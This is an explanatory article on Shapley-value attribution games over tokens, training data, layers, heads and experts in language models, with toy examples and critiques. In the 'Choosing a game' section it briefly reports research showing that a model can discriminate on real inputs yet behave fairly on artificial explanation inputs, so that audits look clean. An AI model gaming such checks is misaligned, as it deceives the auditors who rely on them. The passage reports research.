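The pair's dividend is positive, so the heads and neurons depend on each other. Removing both lowers the game's value by less than the two separate losses combined, because removing the heads already makes most of the neurons' contribution useless. With substitutes, such as the two redundant sentences, removing both lowers the value by more than the separate losses combined.

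The table also shows that when only the heads are players and the neurons are always present, the total divided among the heads is 5.557. The total for the neurons, with the heads always present, is 2.071. Adding the two totals would count the joint product of 1.806 twice.

Shreyas and colleagues measured this only once per model and give no margin of error. They do not interpret the interactions in the other five models, which were much smaller, between −0.360 and 0.248 on their scale.

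### Synergy without coalitions

Researchers can also look for interactions without removing anything. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded the size of each head's output while models wrote 100-token responses. For every pair of heads, they estimated how much information persisted over time in a form available from either head alone (redundancy) and how much was available only from both together (synergy).

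In several model families, synergy was strongest in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated the early and late ones. Untrained models lacked this pattern, and it appeared gradually as one model, Pythia-1B, was trained. This is stronger evidence about middle layers than the entropy scores for TinyLlama, but synergy is a different quantity from a dividend. Two heads can have a strong statistical relationship that doesn't affect the answer, and the content of an output can't be inferred from its size.

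Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues therefore also switched off heads, and found that doing so in order of synergy changed the models' output more than doing so in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random or redundant heads. This confirms that the synergistic heads matter, but not that synergy is the reason. Most of them are in the middle layers, so their location could also explain these effects. Comparing heads with high and low synergy within the same layer would separate the two explanations.

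The same study covers a mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeek V2 Lite. In such a model, the feed-forward part of a layer contains many modules, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Synergy between experts was again highest in the middle layers, and switching off the most synergistic experts first changed the output more than switching experts off in random order.

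A full cooperative game with experts as players would also need a rule for what happens when the router selects an absent expert. The model can either skip that expert's contribution or send the token to the next expert on the router's list. Skipping measures what the model loses without the expert, while rerouting measures how much better the expert is than its replacement. With rerouting, an expert that is used constantly could still get almost no credit if it has a good substitute.

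## The four kinds of game compared

A small invented model shows how the four kinds of game are related. It has two attention-only layers, with two heads in layer 1 and one in layer 2. Its training data contained two identical examples of a rule, either of which is enough to teach it. To apply the rule to a three-token prompt, the model needs tokens 1 and 2 and all three heads, while token 3 has no effect. The score is 6 when everything necessary is present and 0 otherwise, so every reference scores 0.

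Each game changes only its own players. In the token game, for instance, the model has finished its training and all heads run.

| Player | Alone effect | Left-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Token 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Token 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the three heads | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Each of the two layers | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Each of the two training examples | 6 | 0 | 3 |

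Tokens 1 and 2 have a joint dividend of 6, so each gets 3. The heads split a joint dividend of 6 three ways, and the layers split theirs two ways. Each training example has a dividend of 6 by itself and the pair has a dividend of −6, so each example gets 6 − 3 = 3.

Each of the four games divides the model's whole score of 6 among its players, so the credits across all four add up to 24. It makes no sense to add a token's credit to a head's, because both are shares of the same score. Similarly, guests can split a restaurant bill by person or by dish, and each list adds up to the full amount.

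Adding up the credits of a layer's heads doesn't give the layer's credit. Layer 1 gets 3, while its two heads get 4 between them, because the heads hold two of three equal shares of the dividend and the layer holds one of two, as the merging formula predicts. In real models, such gaps also arise because skipping a layer removes its feed-forward part, which keeps running in a head game.

Token 1 and a training example both have a Shapley value of 3, but removing the token loses all 6 points, while removing the example loses nothing because its duplicate remains. Brandsæter and Glad (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use duplicates like these to argue for studying groups of training data. The contrast depends on whether the players are redundant, not on whether they are tokens or examples. Two redundant sentences in a prompt would have the same numbers as the examples here, and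 two examples that each taught half of the rule would have the same numbers as the tokens. Since the Shapley value is 3 in both cases, anyone who plans to remove a player also needs to know its left-out effect.

### When the references differ

In a real model, the references have different scores. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.9. With a blank prompt, it might still give that answer 0.4 because it is biased towards one letter. An untrained model might give it 0.25, and the trained model without its layers 0.1. The total to be divided is then 0.5 in the token game, 0.65 in the data game and 0.8 in the layer game. A credit of 0.25 is half the total in the token game but less than a third in the layer game.

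Researchers sometimes set the reference by convention instead of measuring it. Wang, Mittal and colleagues state the efficiency axiom for training data as a requirement that the credits sum to the full dataset's score, which treats the score without data as zero. Brandsæter and Glad divide a single numerical prediction among groups of training data. They usually define the prediction without data as 0, but say the average outcome may be a better choice if it is known. Suppose a model trained on three groups of house sales predicts a price of $300,000, and the average price is $240,000. With 0 as the reference, the groups divide $300,000. With the average, they divide $60,000 and each group's credit is $80,000 lower, so a group that appeared to raise the prediction by $70,000 now appears to lower it by $10,000.

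### Four games on a looped decision model

Berghaus, Zela and colleagues (2026) played four games on one real model in *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping*. Their results show how much the credits depend on the absence rule and the value function when the model stays the same. The study doesn't compare the four kinds of game, because none of these games has training examples, layers or heads as players.

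The model, Von, has 395 million parameters and chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Berghaus and colleagues retrained it so that nine of its 28 layers can run up to four times in a row, which gives it more computation for hard questions. A small controller decides beforehand how many passes to use. Many of the tests come from StepGame, a collection of short stories about where objects are relative to one another. Each question asks for the relative position of two of the objects. Some sentences in the story form the chain that links the two, and the rest are irrelevant.

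| Players | What happens to absent players | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of tokens, such as the story or the answer options | The loop does not update them | Whether the answer is right, or the log-probability of the right answer |
| Sentences | Deleted | Log-probability of the right answer |
| Sentences | Deleted | The controller's predicted gain from four passes instead of one |
| The controller's four inputs | Take their values from 100 other questions | The controller's predicted gain |

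Each game had few enough players to compute every value exactly. The two games with sentences as players differ only in their value function. The credits separated relevant StepGame sentences from irrelevant ones with an AUROC of 0.82 when the value was the log-probability of the right answer, but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, when it was the controller's predicted gain.

The low figure reflects how the controller behaves, not a failure of the method. The controller assigns one pass to stories with a single sentence and four to stories with seven or more, and it hardly distinguishes between long and short chains among stories of equal length. Relevant and irrelevant sentences lengthen a story by about the same amount, so they get about the same credit.

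The game with the controller's inputs seems to contradict this. Text length is one of those inputs, and it got almost no credit. Nearly all the credit went to two others, the averages of Von's internal states for the story and for the answer options. Berghaus and colleagues conclude that length information reaches the controller through these states. Someone who looked only at this game could easily have concluded that length didn't matter.

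In the token-group game, absent tokens stay in the input with the state they had before the loop, and the other tokens can still use that state. With every group absent, the nine looped layers have no effect, so the total to divide is what Von gains from them. In a layer game with the nine layers as one player, this total would be that player's left-out effect. The token-group game divides it according to where in the text the layers had their effect.

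On StepGame, the story received about two thirds of the credit for the gain in accuracy, the answer options received most of the rest, and irrelevant sentences received almost none. Updating only the options recovered none of the gain, so their credit comes from their joint effect with the story. The split was different on a set of everyday decisions, such as sorting customer requests, where the options received more credit than the text.

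Deleting a sentence tests whether the answer depends on its content, while freezing it tests whether the answer depends on processing it further. A sentence that Von has fully processed before the loop could therefore be essential in the deletion game but contribute nothing in the freezing game.

Irrelevant StepGame sentences that mentioned one of the two objects in the question had negative credit, which suggested that the name itself misled the model. Berghaus and colleagues tested this by changing one letter so that the sentence mentioned another object in the chain, and the changed sentence did just as much harm. Compared with a sentence about an unconnected object, the original lowered accuracy by 4.6 points with one pass and by less than one point with four. The negative credits may come mainly from coalitions in which part of the chain is missing and an irrelevant sentence offers a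 wrong route. The credits were useful for suggesting the experiment, but the experiment was needed to rule out that first explanation.

Berghaus and colleagues warn that their values describe "dependence under the intervention that defines absence, not a causal mechanism". Deleting a sentence can break the chain, and freezing some tokens creates combinations of internal states that did not occur in Von's training. All four games use a single training run, and the team chose some comparisons after seeing earlier results on the same test questions. The difference between 0.82 and 0.46 is too large to be explained by a few unusual questions, but a second training run could produce a controller that behaves differently.

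### Choosing a game

The same object can be evaluated using different kinds of players. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (2024) lists games over pixels, images, whole image collections and trained models, and notes that the players can also be parts of the object being studied. For a language model, the choice usually depends on what the user wants to do and the resources they have.

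| | Token game | Data game | Layer game | Head game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of players | A few sentences to hundreds of tokens | A few sources to millions of examples | Dozens | Hundreds to thousands |
| Cost of one coalition | One run on one prompt | One round of training and a test | One run per test question | One run per test question |
| Access needed | A chat service for deletion, the model's internals for masking | The training data and the means to retrain | The model's parameters | The model's parameters |
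| Realism of partial coalitions | Low for single words, better for sentences and documents | High, unless very little data is left | Low once several layers are missing | Fair with a few heads missing, low with most missing |
| Reference | An empty or blank prompt | An untrained model, or the pretrained model before fine-tuning | A model without layers | A model with only its feed-forward parts |
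| What a user can do | Find the words or passages an answer depends on | Find bad examples, choose data, divide payments | Prune layers or store some less precisely | Remove harmful heads or share out memory |

The games' computing requirements differ by more than the table suggests. Mohammadi's word game took about 50,000 model runs for one prompt. With the same number of random orders (1,000), a game with 32 layers requires 33,000 values, and if each value is the accuracy on 500 questions, that is 16.5 million model runs. A game with 1,000 training examples requires about a million training runs. Anyone without enough computing power for this has to change the game, for example by dividing the progress within a single training run among the examples.

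The data game has the most realistic coalitions, because training on half the data still produces an ordinary model. Removing half the words from a prompt makes it a strange prompt. Unrealistic coalitions make it possible to manipulate the results. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can discriminate on real inputs but behave fairly on the artificial ones that a common Shapley method creates, so that the credits make the model look fair.

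The games also differ in how general their results are. A token game explains one answer to one prompt, while layer and head games usually average over a test set. Zhang and colleagues point out that credits for the input may not reveal that a prediction relies on a sensitive feature, even when the model contains neurons that encode a biased pattern, so an auditor who finds no bias in a token game hasn't shown that the model is free of it.

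*TokenShapley* (2025) describes a search user who reads a generated answer and wonders whether it is correct and which part of the source text produced it. Token credits can answer only the second question, but they help with the first by showing the user which passage to check.

The Shapley value sometimes isn't worth the computation. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) instead estimates the effect of leaving out each passage, which requires only deletions from the complete input. That is enough to tell whether an answer would change without a particular passage.

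### Do the axioms make an explanation?

Only one way of dividing v among the players satisfies the axioms. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that this doesn't make the result an explanation. They write about models with named features, such as age and income, but most of their objections also apply to prompts.

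One objection is that the credits are hard to interpret when a model multiplies its features. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero, and for one person their values are 10 and 0.5. The output is 5. If either feature is absent, the average output is 0, so only the pair has a nonzero dividend, and each feature gets half of it, 2.5. The two credits would be equal whatever the features' values. In a model that adds up its features, by contrast, each credit is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is easy to interpret. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the additivity axiom suits additive models and that the credits give little information about others.

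A defender of the Shapley value would probably reply that an equal split is correct here, because neither feature produces anything without the other. That is a fair account of what each feature contributed, but it doesn't show what would happen if a feature changed. Raising the 0.5 by one adds 10 to the output, while raising the 10 by one adds only 0.5.

Credits can also mislead people who want to change an outcome. Kumar and colleagues describe a score of 2 − (x − 1)² that averages 0 over the population. A person with x = 1 has a score of 2, so x gets a credit of +2. That person might take the positive credit as a reason to increase x, but any change from 1 would lower the score.

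Another objection is based on how people explain things to each other. They usually select a few causes to explain why one thing happened instead of another. Kumar and colleagues take an example from Tim Miller's survey of this research. Beetles of one species grow long wings if they live at a certain temperature and have at least one of two mutations. People prefer to name the temperature as the cause, because every long-winged beetle lived at that temperature, while neither mutation is necessary.

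For a beetle with both mutations, the game has the same structure as the one with the question and the two redundant sentences. The temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, so the ranking agrees with what people say. But for a beetle with only one mutation, the temperature and that mutation get 1/2 each. People's preference for the temperature depends on what other beetles have in common, which a game about one beetle leaves out.

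Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which many data scientists misunderstood Shapley-based results but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use. *Feature Importance* (2023) similarly argues that nobody can say what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. It also questions why a feature's importance in one model should depend on all the smaller models without it. In the pruning experiments with layers and heads, credits from nearly complete models were the better guide, which supports that doubt.

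Some critics have since moved the blame from the Shapley value to the value function. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed", though it already suspected that the trouble came from counting coalitions that should not count. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, defend the Shapley value and reject the usual value function, which is the model's average output when the absent features vary. One of their examples, with convenient numbers, is a model with two yes-or-no features:

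| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input in the last row, feature 1 alone determines the output, which is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. The average output is 0 with both features absent, 1 with only feature 1 present, 2 with only feature 2 present and 1 with both. Feature 1 therefore contributes +1 when it joins first and −1 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 contributes +2 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second, so it gets all the credit, with a value of 1, even though changing it would not change the output for this input.

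Marques-Silva and colleagues instead define the game by whether a set of features guarantees the output, much as a voting game records whether a group of parties has a majority. Feature 1 guarantees the output alone, so it gets all the credit. This works for small models but would be hard to apply to prompts. If part of a prompt is missing, some way of filling it in, such as an instruction to ignore the rest, could nearly always change a language model's answer. Only the complete prompt would then guarantee the answer, and every token would get the same credit.

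Sarpong and Commey reply differently, arguing that every attribution method makes assumptions. When two explanations conflict, they say, the question of which is correct usually has no answer until someone states what each one measures. As evidence that such conflicts are common, they cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting choices such as the value function and the reference. They also distinguish attribution from estimating the effect of changing a feature in the world, which requires further assumptions about causes.

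A checklist makes credits easier to interpret, but much of Kumar and colleagues' criticism still holds. A fully documented credit of +2 would still mislead the person with x = 1. The criticism is strongest for token games, where readers want to know why the model gave an answer. It is weaker when dividing money among the owners of training data, because Shapley designed the axioms for that kind of problem. It also matters less for pruning, where an engineer can remove the layers and test the result.

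### Games that mix kinds of players

Zhang and colleagues leave to future research the question of how patterns in the training data end up in particular neurons. That question involves both a training example and a part of the model, so no game with only one kind of player can answer it. The obvious solution is to put all the players into one game. In the toy model, this gives the following totals.

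| Players in the game | All tokens | All examples | All layers or heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and examples | 5 | 1 | |
| Tokens, examples and layers | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Tokens, examples and heads | 2.3 | 0.3 | 3.4 |

The credits now add up to 6 across all kinds, but the split depends on how finely each kind is divided. Replacing two layers with three heads lowers the tokens' credit, although the prompt is the same. Treating each kind as a single player prevents this and gives 2 to the prompt, 2 to the data and 2 to the model. But it would give equal thirds for any model that scores zero when any one of the prompt, the training or the layers is missing, so the result is as uninformative as the credits in the multiplying model.

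A mixed game also needs an absence rule that specifies the stage at which a player is removed. A researcher could switch off a head after training or train the model without it, though other heads might then learn to perform its function. Switching it off after training raises another problem if training examples are players too. Each coalition of examples produces a newly trained model, and the fifth head in one model may do something quite different from the fifth head in another. Averaging the fifth head's contribution across these models would then combine results from heads that share only a position.

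*Who's responsible?* (Yona, Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) avoids this difficulty with a mixed game whose players are the training examples and the learning algorithm. When the algorithm is absent, a standard baseline algorithm replaces it, so a developer who submits a copy of the baseline gets no credit. The paper rejects a version in which the baseline is also a player, because the copy would then get as much credit as the baseline itself.

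Suppose the new algorithm scores 6 on the full data, the baseline scores 4, and both score 0 without data. If the data count as one player, the algorithm contributes 0 when it joins first and 2 when it joins second, so it gets the average, 1, and the data get the other 5. A standard benchmark would credit the algorithm with the whole improvement of 2. If the data are instead split into many examples, each a separate player, the algorithm's credit is its average lead over the baseline across all sizes of training set. In one experiment, three algorithms reached the same accuracy with 300 examples, but the one that did best with fewer examples got the most credit.

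*2D-Shapley* (Liu, Just and colleagues, 2023) treats the rows and columns of a data table as two separate kinds of player and gives credit to row-column pairs. The rows are people, the columns are measurements, and different organisations own different blocks of the table. An ordinary game with the blocks as players has two problems. Removing a block leaves a hole in the table, and many algorithms can't train on a table with a hole. The usual symmetry axiom would also treat a block of temperatures as interchangeable with a block of humidity readings.

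Their value function h(S, F) therefore uses complete rectangles only, the rows in S and the columns in F. The contribution of the block in row *i* and column *j* is

$$h(S\cup i,F\cup j)-h(S\cup i,F)-h(S,F\cup j)+h(S,F)$$

This is what the row and the column together add beyond what each adds alone. Liu and colleagues replace the symmetry axiom with a weaker one that allows swapping rows only with rows and columns only with columns, and show that their axioms determine a unique value.

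The same construction could combine a data game with a token game. Let h(S, F) be the score of a model trained on the examples in S and given the tokens in F. For the toy model, averaging over both kinds of coalition gives these credits:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Example 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The row sums are the credits from the data game and the column sums are those from the token game, but the total is 6 instead of 12. Each entry shows how much an example contributes through a particular token. The sums match the credits because the toy model scores 0 without data and 0 without a prompt. Any score a real model gets with a blank prompt, or without training, belongs to no pair of example and token. Computing the entries takes no more training runs than the data game alone, since a researcher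 can test every version of the prompt on each trained model, but that is already too many for a large language model.

Mixing different kinds of players is easiest when they all belong to the input. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues could use question words and image patches in one game because the same masking rule applies to both, and evaluating each coalition takes one run of the same model. To save those runs, they trained a second network to predict the credits for new questions, then shifted its predictions so that they add up to the right total.

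*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) studies models that control robots from images and instructions. Each player is one kind of input during one phase of the task, and the value depends on the task's outcome. Besides Shapley values, the study measures interactions between an earlier and a later player. It computes the pair's dividend with a random set of other players already present, then averages over many such sets. As with ordinary dividends, a negative number can indicate redundancy, but it can also mean that one input suppresses the other. In the toy model, this measure is +6 for the two necessary tokens and −6 for the two duplicate examples, although all four players have a Shapley value of 3.
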